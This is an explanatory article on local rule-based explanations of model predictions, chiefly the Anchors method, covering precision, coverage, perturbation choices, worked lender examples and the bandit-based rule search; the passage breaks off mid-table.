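# Local rule-based explanations of model predictions and of agents' actions

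## What a local rule explanation says

A local rule-based explanation explains one output of a machine learning model with an if-then rule. If a few conditions hold, the model gives that output with at least a stated probability, whatever the rest of the input looks like. When a model marks a loan as likely to go bad, for example, the rule might be "if the credit score is 649 or lower, the model predicts a bad loan". Such rules are part of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make complex models understandable to people. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the form known as anchors.

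Anchors treat the model as a black box, which means the method queries the model for outputs but does not use its inner workings. The same method therefore works on a neural network and on four hundred decision trees. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued that this lets developers pick the most accurate model available and replace it later without teaching users a new kind of explanation. They conceded that a black box may be unacceptable in some domains because law or ethics may require an exact explanation.

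A local explanation covers one output for one input, while a global explanation covers the whole model. For many models, nobody can write a short global explanation. A sentiment classifier's vocabulary alone is too large for a handful of rules to cover. Explaining why that classifier called one sentence positive is far easier. However, local findings do not establish global ones because, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin noted in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), a feature that matters across the whole model may not matter near a given input, and vice versa.

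### Predicates, precision and coverage

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives the standard definitions. Let $f$ be the model and $x$ the input whose output $f(x)$ needs explaining. A predicate is one condition on an input, such as "age is over 37" or "the word 'not' is present". A rule $A$ is a set of predicates that must all hold, paired with an output; $A(z)$ is 1 when input $z$ meets all of the predicates and 0 otherwise.

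Testing a rule takes other inputs to try it on. These come from a perturbation distribution $D$, which produces altered copies of $x$: the same sentence with some words swapped, say. Write $D(z|A)$ for the same distribution restricted to copies that satisfy the rule. Precision is then the probability that such a copy gets the same output as the original,

$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z|A)}\left[\mathbf{1}_{f(x)=f(z)}\right],$$

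where the bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they differ. Coverage is the probability that a copy satisfies the rule in the first place:

$$\text{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D(z)}\left[A(z)\right].$$

An anchor is a rule that holds for $x$ and has a precision of at least a chosen threshold $\tau$, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Among the rules that qualify, they prefer the one with the largest coverage.

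*Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) gives a typical result for text. A classifier rated a restaurant review as positive, and the anchor was the four words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. So the classifier rates almost every text containing all four words as positive, and about one text in eight contains them.

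A coverage of one text in eight can mean different things in different papers, because papers differ in what they measure it over. The formula above refers to $D$, whereas Lopardo and colleagues describe coverage as a proportion of the examples in a corpus. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), which compares anchors with a rival method called LORE, measures coverage over the set of instances awaiting explanation and precision over a generated neighbourhood of the input.

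Even with a fixed formula, the values depend on the distribution of inputs. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, show that precision is a special case of a broader measure they call sufficiency, under which every input that fits an explanation should get the output it justifies. They stress that the measure depends on where the system is used. For example, an explanation of an animal recogniser can safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

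Fidelity, the third measure, is the share of inputs in a stated region on which an explanation gives the same output as the model. A rule's fidelity over the inputs that satisfy it equals its precision. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) describes an anchor as a constant local classifier, one that assigns the same label everywhere in its region. Fidelity is the more natural term for explanations that can give different outputs within one region, such as a small decision tree.

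### What a list of weights leaves open

Before anchors, most local methods produced a number for each feature. The best known is LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues' earlier work. LIME makes altered copies of the input by removing parts of it at random, queries the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the predictions. Each copy counts in the fit in proportion to $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ is a chosen width, so closer copies count for more. The user receives the fitted model's weights, which for a text classifier might show how much each word pushed the prediction towards or away from "positive".

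The width $\sigma$ determines which inputs count as near during the fit, but the finished list of weights does not show which other inputs it applies to. For example, a neural network classified the sentence "This is not bad" as positive. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", although only the two words together produced the positive output. A reader who applies the positive weight of "not" to a sentence containing "not good" will misjudge the model, because "not" does not raise the output there. The anchors for the two cases are {"not", "bad"} with output positive and {"not", "good"} with output negative. If a new sentence lacks one of the words in an anchor, the reader knows that the rule does not apply to it.

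Dasgupta and colleagues call such explanations explicitly scoped rules, because anyone can check whether a given input lies inside the region. The region for a local linear model is sometimes unspecified, which makes it unclear what applying the explanation to a second input would mean.

Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME and anchors using simulated users, small programs that applied each explanation to a held-out test set. The comparison covered three tabular datasets (incomes, rearrests and loans) and three types of model. Programs that applied LIME's weights to every test case predicted the model's output correctly between 65.7% and 81.0% of the time, depending on dataset and model. Programs that applied anchors only where the rule held were correct between 93.4% and 99.7% of the time.

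Applying a local explanation everywhere is a weak baseline, so the researchers also gave LIME a confidence cutoff, tuned on the test set itself until its average precision matched that of the anchors. LIME then covered more cases in five of the nine comparisons, and anchors covered more in four. This second result seems more instructive, because the weights carried about as much usable information as the rules, but only for someone who knew the right cutoff. That cutoff ranged from 67% to 91%, and a real user would have no way to work it out. A user study addressed the separate question of whether actual people do better with rules.

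The weights that explain an output also depend on the attribution method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an experiment in which Krishna and colleagues ran six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same output was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey attribute such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, including the perturbation distribution. Rules also depend on the perturbation distribution, so replacing weights with rules does not remove this source of disagreement.

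Rules are not always the better format. The model gave one person in the income dataset a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000, which is close to its decision boundary. The anchor needed nine conditions, from age bracket to country, and a reader could learn little from it except that almost any change would flip the output. Ribeiro and colleagues allow that LIME's weights may be preferable in such cases, provided nobody applies them too broadly.

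### A lender with eight kinds of applicant

To illustrate the measures, suppose a lender approves an application when income is high and there is no past default, or when there is a guarantor. The applicant has a high income, no past default and no guarantor, so the lender approves. Under $D$, the three features are independent and each is true with probability 1/2, so the eight possible cases are equally likely.

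| High income | No past default | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve (the applicant) |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| no | no | no | refuse |

Consider the rule "high income, therefore approve". Four of the eight cases satisfy it, so its coverage is 1/2. The lender approves three of those four, so its precision is 3/4. The exception is the person with a high income, a past default and no guarantor. Adding "no past default" removes that exception. Precision rises to 1, but only two cases in eight now satisfy the rule, and coverage falls to 1/4. Every rule that holds for this applicant can be worked out in the same way:

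| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions at all | 5/8 | 1 |
| high income | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| no past default | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| no guarantor | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| high income, no past default | 1 | 1/4 |
| high income, no guarantor | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| no past default, no guarantor | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1 | 1/8 |

Adding conditions to a rule never increases its coverage, but it can raise or lower its precision. For example, adding "no guarantor" to "high income" lowers precision from 3/4 to 1/2, because the new condition excludes two cases in which approval was certain.

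The threshold determines which rule a user gets. At $\tau = 0.95$ two rules qualify, and "high income, no past default" is chosen over the full description of the applicant because it covers twice as many cases. Ribeiro and colleagues dismissed rules like the full description as perfectly precise but useless, since they fit only the person they describe. At $\tau = 0.7$ either "high income" or "no past default" qualifies on its own. At $\tau = 0.6$ the chosen rule has no conditions, which amounts to saying that the lender approves most people.

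That last outcome also occurs in practice. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) ran Anchors with a 95% threshold and found an average of only 0.19 features per explanation on a credit card dataset. One class was so common there that the empty rule often met the threshold. Experiments also show the trade-off between the two measures. *ReasonX* (2026) averaged results over 100 test instances and found that demanding more confidence from Anchors made its rules longer and reduced their coverage. For the paper's own method, which reads rules off a decision tree fitted in advance, coverage instead rose with the confidence demanded. This method may return no rule for an instance that the tree classifies with too little confidence, which could account for some of the difference.

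The rule "high income, no past default" has precision exactly 1 because, with those two values fixed, changing the remaining feature never changes the decision. Such a set of feature values is known as an abductive explanation, the term Koriche and Bounia (2026) use in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*. Anyone can verify one in an eight-row table by reading the rows, but verifying one for a real model takes a formal proof.

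The lender's decisions can also be summarized as a list of weights. If approval is coded as 1 and refusal as 0, an ordinary least-squares fit to the eight cases gives high income and a clean record a weight of 1/4 each, a guarantor a weight of 3/4, and a constant of zero. (LIME would count cases near the applicant more heavily, which would change the numbers but not the format.) The applicant's weights sum to 1/2, halfway between refusal and approval, even though the decision was certain. A reader also couldn't tell from these weights that a high income makes no difference to someone with a past default.

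A fidelity score should be reported with the region over which it is measured. If the rule "high income, no past default" is read as a complete account of the lender, so that everyone else is refused, it matches the lender's decisions in five of the eight cases. Read the same way, "high income" and "approve everyone" also match in five. The three rules have precisions of 1, 3/4 and 5/8, but the same fidelity over the whole input space, because this reading assumes that every case outside a rule's conditions is refused, and the rule makes no claim about those cases.

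Koriche and Bounia define the local relevance of a set of features as the probability that the output stays the same when those features keep this applicant's values and the others are drawn from $D$. Global relevance is the average local relevance over random applicants. The guarantor feature has the highest global relevance of any single feature, at 13/16, while income and default record each reach 9/16. Yet for this applicant, "no guarantor" is the worst rule in the table, with a precision of 1/4. The guarantor feature is therefore the best starting point for understanding the lender in general, but income and default record are more useful for understanding this applicant's result.

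### When the model is an agent

The lender handles each file separately, but in reinforcement learning a model acts over many steps, so we need a few more terms. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) gives the usual definitions. At each step an agent is in a state, described by a set of feature values, and chooses an action. The policy is the function that determines this choice. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action in a given state. The environment then moves to a new state. This move is called a transition, and $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results when an agent follows a policy in its environment.

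Like a classifier, a policy maps inputs to outputs, in this case states to actions, so a rule can explain one action just as it explains one loan decision. Saulières treats single actions, sequences of actions and whole policies as separate targets of explanation. Single actions and sequences should be kept apart because an agent's output changes its next input. A robot that turns left instead of right faces a different corridor, whereas refusing one loan applicant doesn't change the next applicant's file.

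*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how errors can compound when an agent learns by copying an expert. Suppose the agent errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the states that the expert visits. If errors had no effect on later states, the expected number of mistakes in $T$ steps would be $T\epsilon$. But one mistake can take the agent to states the expert never visited, where its error rate may be much higher, so the upper bound on expected mistakes rises to $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, that bound is 25 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.5 if errors had no effect on later states. The paper is about training, but the dependence of later states on earlier actions also matters for explanations. A rule's precision of 0.95 over altered copies of one state doesn't measure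 its precision on the states that follow once an action has changed.

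## How an input is split into conditions and perturbed

The lender's form had three yes-or-no questions, and the example assumed that all eight combinations of answers were equally likely. Real inputs are rarely this simple. Before searching for a rule, someone has to choose which predicates it may use and which distribution $D$ the altered copies come from. Both choices affect the result, because a rule can only contain the chosen predicates and its precision is an average over $D$.

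The predicates can differ from the features that the model reads. A text classifier may turn each word into a long vector of numbers, which would mean nothing in a rule, so Ribeiro and colleagues used the presence of individual words instead. For a part-of-speech tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, they also used the tags of neighbouring words. The tagger labelled "play" as a noun in "I went to a play yesterday", and the anchor was "the previous word is a determiner". That rule also covers "the play" and "every play", whereas the nearest equivalent using only words would have been a rule about the word "a".

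### Tables

In a table, categorical features such as marital status can be used directly as predicates. Numerical features must first be cut into intervals (discretised), because a rule that required an income of exactly 35,000 would cover almost nobody. Alibi, an open-source library with its own version of Anchors, by default cuts each numerical feature at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the training data, so each of the four intervals contains about a quarter of the people.

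Percentiles depend only on the data, so the cuts may fall far from the point where the model's output changes. Suppose a model approves all applicants who earn more than 30,000, and only them. Incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 80,000, which puts the cuts at 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000. For an applicant who earns 35,000, the most precise rule available is "income above 20,000". Its precision is 5/6, because a sixth of the people it covers earn between 20,000 and 30,000. Conditions on other features can't help, since the model ignores them. With a cut at 30,000, the rule "income above 30,000" would have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 5/8.

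According to Alibi's documentation, discretisation sometimes prevents any rule from reaching the precision threshold, and the library then returns the best rule it found, although it is not an anchor. Users should therefore check the reported precision instead of assuming it is at least 0.95. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, lists arbitrary thresholds among the method's limitations. In the example above, a reader could easily mistake 20,000 for the model's real cutoff.

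*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) mentions two other ways to handle numbers. Delaunay and colleagues look for the smallest number of intervals that separates inputs of different classes. Amoukou and Brunel developed similar rules that work on continuous features without first dividing them into intervals.

The second decision is how to make the altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues fix the predicates in the rule and take the other values together from one row of a dataset. To test "high income", for example, they would combine a high income with a real person's default record and guarantor status. This preserves the links between the sampled features, so a copy won't pair an age of 19 with thirty years of work experience unless the rule fixes one of the two.

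In tabular data, a copy can resemble any row of the dataset in the features that the fixed predicates don't cover. *MAnchors* (2025), which proposes a faster version of the algorithm, is therefore imprecise when it describes the copies as near $x$.

Fixing some features and sampling the others can also produce combinations that no one in the data has. For example, a dataset might have no guarantors, with half the people having a high income and no past default and the other half having a low income and a past default. The lender approves everyone in the rows that satisfy "high income", so the rule's precision is 1. If we instead write "high income" into randomly chosen rows, half of the copies have a past default and the lender refuses them, so precision falls to 1/2. The first calculation follows the formal definition of $D(z|A)$, and the second follows the sampling procedure. The two always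 agree when the features are independent, as they were in the original lender example.

### The same lender with different applicants

The lender example shows how much precision depends on $D$. Suppose the lender keeps the same policy, but 90% of applicants now have no past default and 60% have a guarantor. Half of all applicants still have a high income, and the three features are still independent. The lender refuses high earners only if they have a past default and no guarantor, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The precision of "high income" therefore rises from 0.75 to 0.96.

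| Rule | Precision before | Precision now | Coverage before | Coverage now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no conditions at all | 0.625 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| high income | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| no past default | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| no guarantor | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| high income, no past default | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| high income, no guarantor | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| no past default, no guarantor | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
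| all three | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.18 |

At a threshold of 0.95, "high income" now qualifies and is chosen over "high income, no past default" because it has slightly more coverage, so the applicant's explanation no longer mentions the default record. The lender still refuses high earners with a past default and no guarantor, but such people are now rare. Two branches of a bank could therefore use the same model and give the same applicant different explanations. Only rules with a precision of exactly 1 are unaffected, because no change in the probabilities can introduce an exception.

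Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured how much precision can change for trained models. They used small neural networks whose weights and activations are all either −1 or 1, so that each network could be translated into a logical formula. They ran Anchors on 300 inputs from each of three datasets, and the average precision it reported was above 0.99. They then used a program that approximately counts a formula's solutions to estimate, for each rule, the share of all feature combinations satisfying the rule that received the same output as the original input.

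The counted precision averaged 0.34 below the reported precision for incomes, 0.25 below for rearrests and 0.13 below for loans. When the researchers counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule, the gaps shrank to 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08.

Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors' estimates can be unrealistically high. However, Anchors sampled from a dataset, whereas the count gave equal weight to every combination of feature values, including combinations that may describe no real person. The gaps between the two figures therefore don't establish that Anchors misjudged precision under its own $D$, but they are a reason to distrust a precision of 0.99 when the inputs come from a different distribution.

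### Text

To test a candidate anchor for a text, the algorithm keeps the anchor's words and randomly changes some of the others. Ribeiro and colleagues' paper describes replacing a word with another of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. The resulting sentences are grammatical but don't always make sense. In an example with a system that answers questions about pictures, one altered version of "What animal is featured in this picture?" was "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" The system answered "dog" to both questions, and the anchor was the single word "What".

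Lopardo and colleagues found that the official software doesn't include this scheme. By default, it replaces words with the token "UNK" (for "unknown"), and it can also use BERT, a language model that predicts missing words from their context. Alibi offers all three kinds of replacement.

The choice of replacement can determine whether an explanation contains any words. For example, a classifier might give a positive output if a text contains "good", "great" or "nice". The input is "This is a good book", and each word has a 1/2 chance of being replaced. If the replacement is "UNK", the rule with no conditions has a precision of 1/2, so the anchor has to include "good". If the replacements are similar words, and "good" becomes "great" or "nice" in nine out of ten cases where it is replaced, the precision of the empty rule is 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.95. That is enough for the empty rule to qualify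 as an anchor, and the user would not learn which words matter. Alibi lets users restrict replacements to the most similar words, and a tight restriction makes this outcome more likely.

### What text anchors name when the model is simple

In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo and colleagues tested Anchors on models simple enough that anyone can see which words matter. They proved that the default "UNK" scheme is equivalent to replacing each word outside the anchor independently with probability one half. Their theory covers binary classifiers that use TF-IDF, which multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by a weight that is larger for words found in few documents. "UNK" is not in the vocabulary, so for these classifiers replacing a word is the same as deleting it.

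The proofs also assume an exhaustive search that considers every possible anchor, keeps those with a precision of at least 0.95, and picks the shortest, breaking ties by precision. The official software also looks for short anchors instead of calculating coverage, but it uses a faster approximate search based on bandit sampling.

To check that the simplification was reasonable, the researchers compared the anchors from the two searches using Jaccard similarity, the number of words two anchors share divided by the number of words in either. The similarity was 1.00 for simple rules and decision trees. For three other types of model, it was 0.87 to 0.93 on restaurant reviews, which averaged 11 words, and 0.68 to 0.75 on Yelp reviews, which averaged 133. The theory therefore describes explanations of short texts more accurately than those of long texts.

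In one result, a classifier gives a positive output if a text contains either "good" or both "not" and "bad". When a text contains all three words, the exhaustive search returns only "good", because that word alone is enough for a positive output and the search selects short anchors over longer ones.

Oddly, a word can drop out of an explanation because it appears more often in the input. Suppose a classifier requires both "very" and "good", and a review contains "good" once and "very" $m$ times. If the anchor is just "good", the output changes only when every "very" is removed, which happens with probability $2^{-m}$, so the anchor's precision is $1 - 2^{-m}$. With four occurrences of "very", the precision is 0.9375, just below the threshold, and the anchor must include both words. With five, it is 0.969, and "very" drops out. The official software usually produced the same result in 100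 runs.

The shorter anchor meets the definition, since a copy of this review will almost always contain "very". But someone who applies it to a new review containing "good" and no "very" will predict the wrong output. LIME's sampling avoids this effect because, as Lopardo and colleagues point out, it removes all occurrences of a word at once. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) also found that anchors depend on word repetition, including for a classifier that can reach a positive output in two separate ways.

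For linear classifiers, the output is positive when a weighted sum of the word scores plus a constant $\lambda_0$ is above zero. Let $\lambda_j$ be the classifier's weight for word $j$, $v_j$ its TF-IDF weight, $m_j$ the number of times it occurs in the text, and $a_j$ the number of those occurrences that the anchor keeps. Each occurrence outside the anchor survives half the time, so word $j$ contributes $\lambda_j v_j (m_j + a_j)/2$ to the sum on average. In a text with many different words, the sum of all these coin flips roughly follows a normal distribution, which gives

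$$\text{prec}(A) \approx P\left(Z > \frac{-\lambda_0 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \lambda_j v_j (m_j + a_j)}{\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j^2 v_j^2 (m_j - a_j)}}\right),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of distinct words, and it applies to anchors no longer than half the text.

Using this approximation and a condition on the constant, Lopardo and colleagues proved that the search adds words in order of $\lambda_j v_j$, largest first, until the anchor is precise enough. It never includes a word that lowers the output. This order is desirable because the words with the largest $\lambda_j v_j$ raise the output most.

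The official software follows this order less closely. The researchers trained logistic models on three sets of reviews and compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp reviews and 0.32 for IMDB film reviews. For texts that the model gave a probability below 0.75 of being positive, the averages rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. When a model is very confident, many anchors pass the threshold, and the software picks among them roughly at random. An anchor for a confident prediction is therefore weak evidence that its words matter more than others.

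Neural networks showed a similar pattern when the researchers replaced $\lambda_j$ with the network's partial derivative for each word, which measures how strongly a small change in that word's score affects the output. For networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, the average similarities over all positive texts ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. These results are experimental, and their extension to other differentiable classifiers is a conjecture.

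Lopardo and colleagues also proved that an exhaustive search with exact precisions never selects a word that has no effect on the model's output, but the official software can. They gave the word "indie" a weight of zero in a logistic model, so it could not affect the output, and ran the software 100 times on one text. "Indie" appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors. The researchers suspect that the approximate search caused this. Sampling error may also contribute, since their proof does not cover an exhaustive search that estimates precision from samples.

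### Images and unrealistic copies

Ribeiro and colleagues divide an image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels. Each patch is a possible condition. To test a set of patches, they keep those patches and cover the rest with another image. Alibi can instead fill each remaining patch with its average value.

Ribeiro and colleagues used their method to explain why the image classifier Inception-V3 labelled a picture "beagle". The anchor consisted of several parts of the dog. In some of the perturbed copies, these parts appeared underwater, in the sky or on a human body, and the network still gave "beagle" a probability above 90%. They call this distribution of images "quite unrealistic", but they learned from it that the network can recognise a beagle even when its legs aren't visible. They also warn that such perturbations can't be used to compare the explanations of different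 images.

Strange copies are useful for testing a network's weaknesses. They are less useful for predicting how the network will treat ordinary photographs, because precision averages over inputs unlike any the network will receive in use. The same concern applies to text containing "UNK". Lopardo and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues on how such meaningless sentences can fool a classifier. For an agent, the equivalent problem is a perturbed state that it could never reach.

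Sarpong and Commey note that LIME's perturbation distribution is closely related to that of Anchors, so unrealistic copies can affect LIME too. Ribeiro and colleagues want a distribution that is varied enough to reveal the model's behaviour but acts on parts of the input that people can understand.

Language models are the main proposal for making text copies more realistic. Lopardo and colleagues repeated their neural network experiment with BERT replacements, using 50 restaurant reviews and the 3-layer network. The anchors had an average similarity of 0.83 with the words their theory picked out, compared with 0.68 for "UNK" on the restaurant reviews as a whole. However, BERT was ten times slower and produced longer anchors, probably because a replacement word can add its own meaning. Changing "fine" to "awful", for example, adds a complaint, whereas deleting "fine" only removes some praise.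 They did not test whether the BERT anchors better predicted the classifier's output on real reviews.

Even a language model can produce odd sentences if it fills several gaps independently. Two adjacent gaps in a text about a city might fit either "New York" or "Los Angeles", but independent choices could produce "New Angeles". Alibi's faster setting fills gaps independently, while a slower one fills them one at a time, so that each choice takes account of the previous ones. To save more time, the faster setting can also reuse the same pattern of gaps for several copies. A user who needs 100 copies can generate them from ten patterns, but the rule is then tested on only ten different selections of words to change.

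## How the Anchors algorithm finds a rule

Given the predicates and the distribution $D$, finding an anchor is a search problem. The lender's three predicates gave eight possible rules, few enough to list in a table. A text with 133 different words has $2^{133}$ possible rules, and for most models nobody can calculate the exact precision of even one. The Anchors algorithm therefore builds rules one condition at a time and estimates their precision from samples.

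### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues state the problem as

$$\max_{A}\ \text{cov}(A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{prec}(A)\ge\tau)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The aim is still to find the anchor with the largest coverage. The probability is needed because the algorithm estimates a rule's precision from a random set of altered copies. The true precision is a fixed number, such as 3/4 for "high income" under the lender's original distribution, but the random set may make a rule look more precise than it is. $\delta$ limits that risk.

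During the search, the Anchors algorithm selects which rules to test next and how many copies each one needs. Ribeiro and colleagues could instead have generated a very large set of copies, queried the model on all of them and run an existing rule-learning program on the results, but they decided this would take too many model queries, especially for text.

### Growing a rule one condition at a time

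The simplest version of the algorithm is greedy. It starts with the empty rule, which covers every input. It then forms candidate rules, each adding one predicate that is true of $x$, and keeps the candidate with the highest estimated precision. It repeats this step until the rule qualifies as an anchor. The search always ends, because the full description of $x$ is an anchor.

The greedy version never calculates coverage. It returns the shortest anchor it finds, on the assumption that short rules tend to cover more inputs and are easier to read.

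The published pseudocode starts by testing rules with one condition, but the code published by Seldon, the company behind Alibi, first tests the empty rule on 100 copies. With that code's default $\delta$ of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.95, the empty rule passes if all 100 copies get the original output. If even one doesn't, the search moves on to longer rules. An empty rule with a true precision of 0.99 has only a 37% chance of passing, so the user will often get a condition that the definition of an anchor doesn't require.

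### Choosing among the candidates

A few copies are enough to rule out a bad candidate, so testing every candidate on the same number of copies would waste queries. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. Each candidate rule is an arm. Pulling an arm means drawing one copy that satisfies the rule and querying the model. The reward is 1 if the output matches $f(x)$ and 0 if it doesn't. An arm's average reward is the rule's precision.

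The algorithm only has to identify the best arm, whereas a gambler wants to win as much as possible along the way. Kaufmann (2014), in *Minimisation du regret vs. Exploration pure*, explains the difference with a medical trial. A doctor may want to heal as many patients as possible during the trial, or to identify the best treatment for future patients. The second aim is called pure exploration and requires a different way of sampling. In an example with six arms and about 1,000 pulls, an algorithm designed for the first aim pulled one arm 785 times. One designed for pure exploration pulled two arms that were hard to rank a total of 721 times, and rarely pulled the arms that were clearly better or worse.

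That second algorithm, KL-LUCB, is the one Anchors uses. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*, introduced it. It keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on the precision of each candidate. The bounds rely on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two probabilities $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The divergence is zero when $p=q$ and grows as they move apart. Suppose the algorithm has tested a rule on $n$ copies and a share $\hat p$ of them got the original output. The bounds are then

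$$L=\min\{q\le\hat p:\ n\,d(\hat p,q)\le\beta\},\qquad U=\max\{q\ge\hat p:\ n\,d(\hat p,q)\le\beta\}.$$

The bounds $L$ and $U$ are based on the fact that, if the true precision were $q$, the probability of observing a share at least as far from $q$ as $\hat p$, on the same side, would be at most $e^{-n\,d(\hat p,q)}$. The interval from $L$ to $U$ excludes the values of $q$ for which this limit is below $e^{-\beta}$. For example, if 30 of 40 copies agree and $\beta$ is 3, the interval runs from 0.56 to 0.89, extending further below the observed share of 0.75 than above it.

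The number $\beta$ sets how cautious the bounds are. In Kaufmann's version it is

$$\beta(t,\delta)=\ln\frac{k_1Kt^{\alpha}}{\delta},$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates, $t$ is the current round of sampling, and $\alpha$ and $k_1$ are constants with $\alpha>1$ and $k_1>1+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}$.

In each round, the algorithm picks two rules: the one with the highest observed precision, $A$, and whichever of the others has the highest upper bound, $A'$. It draws a new copy for each and updates their bounds. Sampling stops when the upper bound of $A'$ exceeds the lower bound of $A$ by no more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $A^*$ is the candidate with the highest true precision, the chosen rule then satisfies

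$$P(\text{prec}(A)\ge\text{prec}(A^*)-\varepsilon)\ge 1-\delta.$$

A method with this guarantee is called $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-PAC, for "probably approximately correct" (Aziz, Anderton and colleagues, 2018, *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence*). The $\delta$ corresponds to "probably" and the $\varepsilon$ to "approximately".

The lender example shows why the algorithm needs a tolerance. "High income" and "no past default" both have a precision of exactly 3/4, so no number of copies can establish that one is better. With $\varepsilon=0$, sampling could end only if the algorithm wrongly concluded that one was. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the constants in Seldon's code ($\alpha=1.1$ and $k_1=405.5$), sampling ends after about 2,800 copies for each of the two rules, assuming their observed precisions stay at 0.75. "No guarantor", with a precision of 1/4,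 drops out after fewer than 30 copies.

Ribeiro and colleagues say that KL-LUCB can need very many samples to separate two candidates. They suggest a larger $\varepsilon$, a larger $\delta$ or a cap on the number of samples. If the algorithm reached the cap, the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Accepting or rejecting a rule

The best candidate may still fall short of the threshold $\tau$, so the algorithm runs a separate test on it. The algorithm accepts the rule as an anchor if its lower bound is above $\tau$ and rejects it if its upper bound is below $\tau$. If $\tau$ lies between the two bounds, the algorithm draws more copies until one of the bounds crosses $\tau$.

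Seldon's code uses a looser test, which accepts a rule if the observed precision is at least $\tau$ and the lower bound is above $\tau-0.05$. Suppose the threshold is 0.95, the search is greedy, and 190 of 200 copies agree. The observed precision is 0.95 and the lower bound is 0.903, so Seldon's code accepts the rule, whereas the published test would continue sampling. With a true precision of 0.93, a rule would get at least 190 of 200 copies to agree about one time in six.

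### Beam search

Greedy search keeps only one rule at a time, so it can't undo a bad choice, and it ignores coverage. The lender from the previous section, most of whose applicants had no past default, shows the problem with ignoring coverage. If the precision threshold is 0.79, the empty rule narrowly fails, with a precision of 0.78. "High income" has a precision of 0.96 and a coverage of 0.5, while "no past default" has a precision of 0.80 and a coverage of 0.9. Both qualify, and "no past default" is the better anchor because it covers more. The greedy algorithm picks "high income" for its higher precision and stops.

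Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used beam search for all their published examples and experiments. Beam search keeps the $B$ most precise candidates of each length and extends them all. KL-LUCB chooses these candidates as before, except that it now compares the kept rule with the lowest lower bound and the discarded rule with the highest upper bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the least precise rule it keeps has a precision within $\varepsilon$ of that of the least precise rule in the true top $B$.

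The algorithm tests each kept rule against the threshold and stores the accepted rule with the largest coverage. From then on, it discards any candidate that doesn't cover more than this rule. This can't lose a better anchor, because adding conditions never increases coverage. When no candidates remain, the algorithm returns the stored rule.

The published settings are $B=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\tau=0.95$. With them, each explanation in the paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues call the values of $B$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ reasonable and leave it to future work to analyze how much they matter. The search function in Seldon's code uses a beam width of 1 by default, which makes the search greedy.

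The table shows the search for the original lender, starting from the empty rule and using the published settings. It assumes that the estimates lead to the right decisions.

| Conditions | Rule | True precision | Coverage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty rule | 5/8 | 1 | reject, extend |
| 1 | high income | 3/4 | 1/2 | reject, extend |
| 1 | no past default | 3/4 | 1/2 | reject, extend |
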